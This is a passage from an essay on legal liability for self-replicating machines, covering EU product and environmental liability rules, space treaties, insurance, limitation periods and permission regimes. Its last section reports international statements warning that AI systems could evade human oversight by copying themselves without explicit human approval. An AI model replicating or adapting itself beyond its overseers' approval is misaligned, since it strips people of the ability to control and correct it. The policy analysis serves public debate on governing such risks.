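| Loss on the neighbour's coast | Product Liability Directive | Environmental Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| A machine injures a swimmer | Compensation | Nothing |
| Machines undermine a family's jetty | Compensation | Nothing |
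| Machines wreck a fishing company's nets | Nothing | Nothing |
| A fishing crew loses a season's income | Nothing | Nothing |
| Seagrass dies in a protected habitat | Nothing | Restoration at the firm's expense |
| An unprotected beach loses its sand | Nothing | Probably nothing |

The product rules therefore do not cover harm to nature alone. The fishing company and its crew would have to use national law, where they might face the same difficulty as the auctioneers. The sand is an awkward case because stripping a beach does not contaminate it, though the neighbour might be able to count the loss as damage to coastal waters. According to a summary by EU Monitor, the amended directive also refers to the EU's marine strategy law, which should help with harm in the sea.

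The neighbouring country could also bring a claim against the state that issued the licence. Under customary international law, a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not seriously harm another country. The International Court of Justice held in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, that states must assess the likely effects across the border before approving an industrial project that could do serious harm there. The licensing authority assessed only one machine on its own beach, so its government would have a weak defence.

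### Machines built on the Moon

Governments carry much more of the responsibility in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes a state responsible for its companies' activities there as well as its own, and requires it to authorise and continuously supervise what the companies do. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a "launching state" is one that launches an object, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. That state has to pay for any damage the object does on the Earth's surface or to an aircraft in flight, even without fault, but pays for damage to another country's spacecraft or equipment in space only if it was at fault.

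These rules assume that everything people put in space left the Earth on a rocket. The convention defines a "space object" as including its component parts and launch vehicle, but does not otherwise define the term. If a machine made of lunar soil builds another, and the second machine crushes another country's telescope, it is doubtful whether anyone launched the second machine.

A lawyer for the telescope's owner could reply that the Outer Space Treaty's article on ownership mentions objects "constructed on a celestial body", so its drafters did not think that only launched hardware mattered. The lawyer could add that the duty to authorise and supervise applies to a country's activities, whatever the origin of the machines, and that an activity that begins with a launched seed is still the same activity after ten generations. The simplest argument is that the second machine is a product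 of the first, as debris is a product of the satellite it came from. But debris consists of pieces that somebody launched, and the second machine may contain nothing from Earth.

Closure, the extent to which a machine can supply its own parts and materials, affects whether a state can be held liable for the copies. The lunar machine that Ellery and Eiben designed would need salt from Earth to make each copy, and other designs would import their electronics. If a copy contains a chip made on Earth, a particular state launched that chip, which gives a victim some basis for a claim against that state. A machine that supplied all its own parts would be the most useful on the Moon but the hardest to fit into the convention. Governments could settle the matter by agreeing that the state that launches a replicator is also the launching state of all its descendants.

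Even that would protect only people and property. The convention does not provide compensation for damage to the Moon itself, although the Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds. In *The Ethics of Unintended Consequences*, the former American diplomat Michaud (2013) points out that new instructions could take years to reach a probe in another star system, and that its senders would wait years more to learn whether it had carried them out. A government could authorise such a probe but could not supervise it in any ordinary sense. Michaud's main ethical advice to designers was not to give these machines the ability to reproduce, but no treaty includes this restriction.

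### When liability comes too late

Most of these rules work by finding a responsible party after the damage and sending it the bill. Replicators make each step harder.

The recitals of the Environmental Liability Directive state that liability needs identifiable polluters, measurable damage and a causal link between them, and is unsuitable for widespread pollution that nobody can trace to particular people. The firm's 64 buyers, whose identical machines mixed in one bay, might escape liability for this reason. Product liability works better in such a case, because a victim can sue the maker without knowing which owner's machine caused the damage. It fails when there are several makers, or when the design has been copied from published plans and there is no commercial maker to sue.

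If the maker is known but bankrupt, the product rules allow member states to set up schemes to compensate victims but do not require it. The environmental rules encourage insurance and other financial guarantees without making them compulsory, and let the authorities repair the damage themselves if they cannot make the operator do it. The arrangement for oil spills is better. Shipowners are liable up to a limit, and an international fund, paid for by companies that receive oil by sea, covers losses beyond it. The fund works because the oil arriving at ports can be measured. Self-replicating machines involve no similar deliveries on which to charge a levy, and an insurer that set a premium for one machine in the first year would be covering 4,096 in the sixth. Insurers could sensibly cover such machines only if there were a reliable limit on the number of copies, such as Ellery's shrinking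 tail. Compulsory insurance would then give builders a strong reason to include such a limit.

When machines copy themselves, it is unclear which machine starts the time limit for claims. Claims under the product rules generally expire ten years after the manufacturer puts the product that caused the damage on the market or into service, or 25 years if an injury takes long enough to appear. If the period starts with the firm's first machine, ordinary claims end after the twentieth round of copying, even if a machine built the week before did the damage. If each copy has its own period, claims can continue for as long as the machines keep copying themselves, but the firm may deny that it put the copy that did the damage into service. A victim's best argument might be that the copy is a new product, which the firm put into service by releasing a machine it knew would build it.

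The environmental rules stop applying 30 years after the emission, event or incident that caused the damage. For something that multiplies, the event could be read as either the original release or each new invasion. Under the first reading, if Queensland had had such a rule when it released its cane toads in 1935, claims would have ended in 1965, while the toads were still spreading. A legislature that wanted to deal with replicators could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to start the 30-year period when the damage occurs.

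Some damage cannot be repaired, however quickly somebody pays. The Environmental Liability Directive therefore allows restoration elsewhere, so the firm might have to plant seagrass in another bay if the first could not recover. That is reasonable for a common plant, but it would not make up for losing a species that lived only in the bay the machines had filled. The new seagrass would not last long either if the machines could reach it.

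The same directive does require operators to act before damage happens, but only once there is an "imminent threat", which means that damage is sufficiently likely in the near future. This wording works better for a cracked tank than for a population that keeps doubling. In the firm's first year, the shore held only a few machines and had room for 2,048, so few officials would have called damage imminent. It became plainly imminent only when the shore was almost full. A duty that starts when the first machine can copy itself would cost far less to carry out.

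### Permission before copying

European law forbids the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms without official consent. There is no general equivalent for machines that copy themselves. The nearest proposals concern artificial intelligence, and most have no legal force.

The Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California, are an early example. Pan and colleagues mention Stephen Hawking, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk among the thousands who endorsed them. The principle on self-replication calls for strict safety and control measures on any AI system designed to improve or copy itself in a way that could rapidly increase its quality or quantity. It does not forbid such systems and is not binding.

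In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union used similar language, recognising that severe risks could arise from systems able to evade human oversight, including by replicating and adapting without explicit human approval. A statement by governments carries more political weight than one by scientists, but the ministers described a risk and did not undertake to prohibit it. A public appeal in September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026 and gave self-replication as one of its examples.

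AI companies have adopted related rules of their own. According to Pan and colleagues, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all rated self-replication without human involvement at the highest level of risk. But a company can rewrite its policy, and a victim usually can't sue over it. The closest thing to binding law on self-replication is the European Union's AI Act. It requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its recitals mention models that copy themselves as one source. The Act does not require anyone to approve each copy.

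None of these rules would have applied to the firm's machine, a propeller-driven chemical plant that needed no AI model. If a legislature extended the Beijing wording to physical machines, it would also have to define approval. The firm had explicit human approval to put a self-copying machine on the beach, and could argue that this covered every copy the machine was built to make. The authority would answer that it had approved only one machine. A rule that required permission for a stated number of copies, and made the machines stop copying when they reached it, would leave much less room for dispute.
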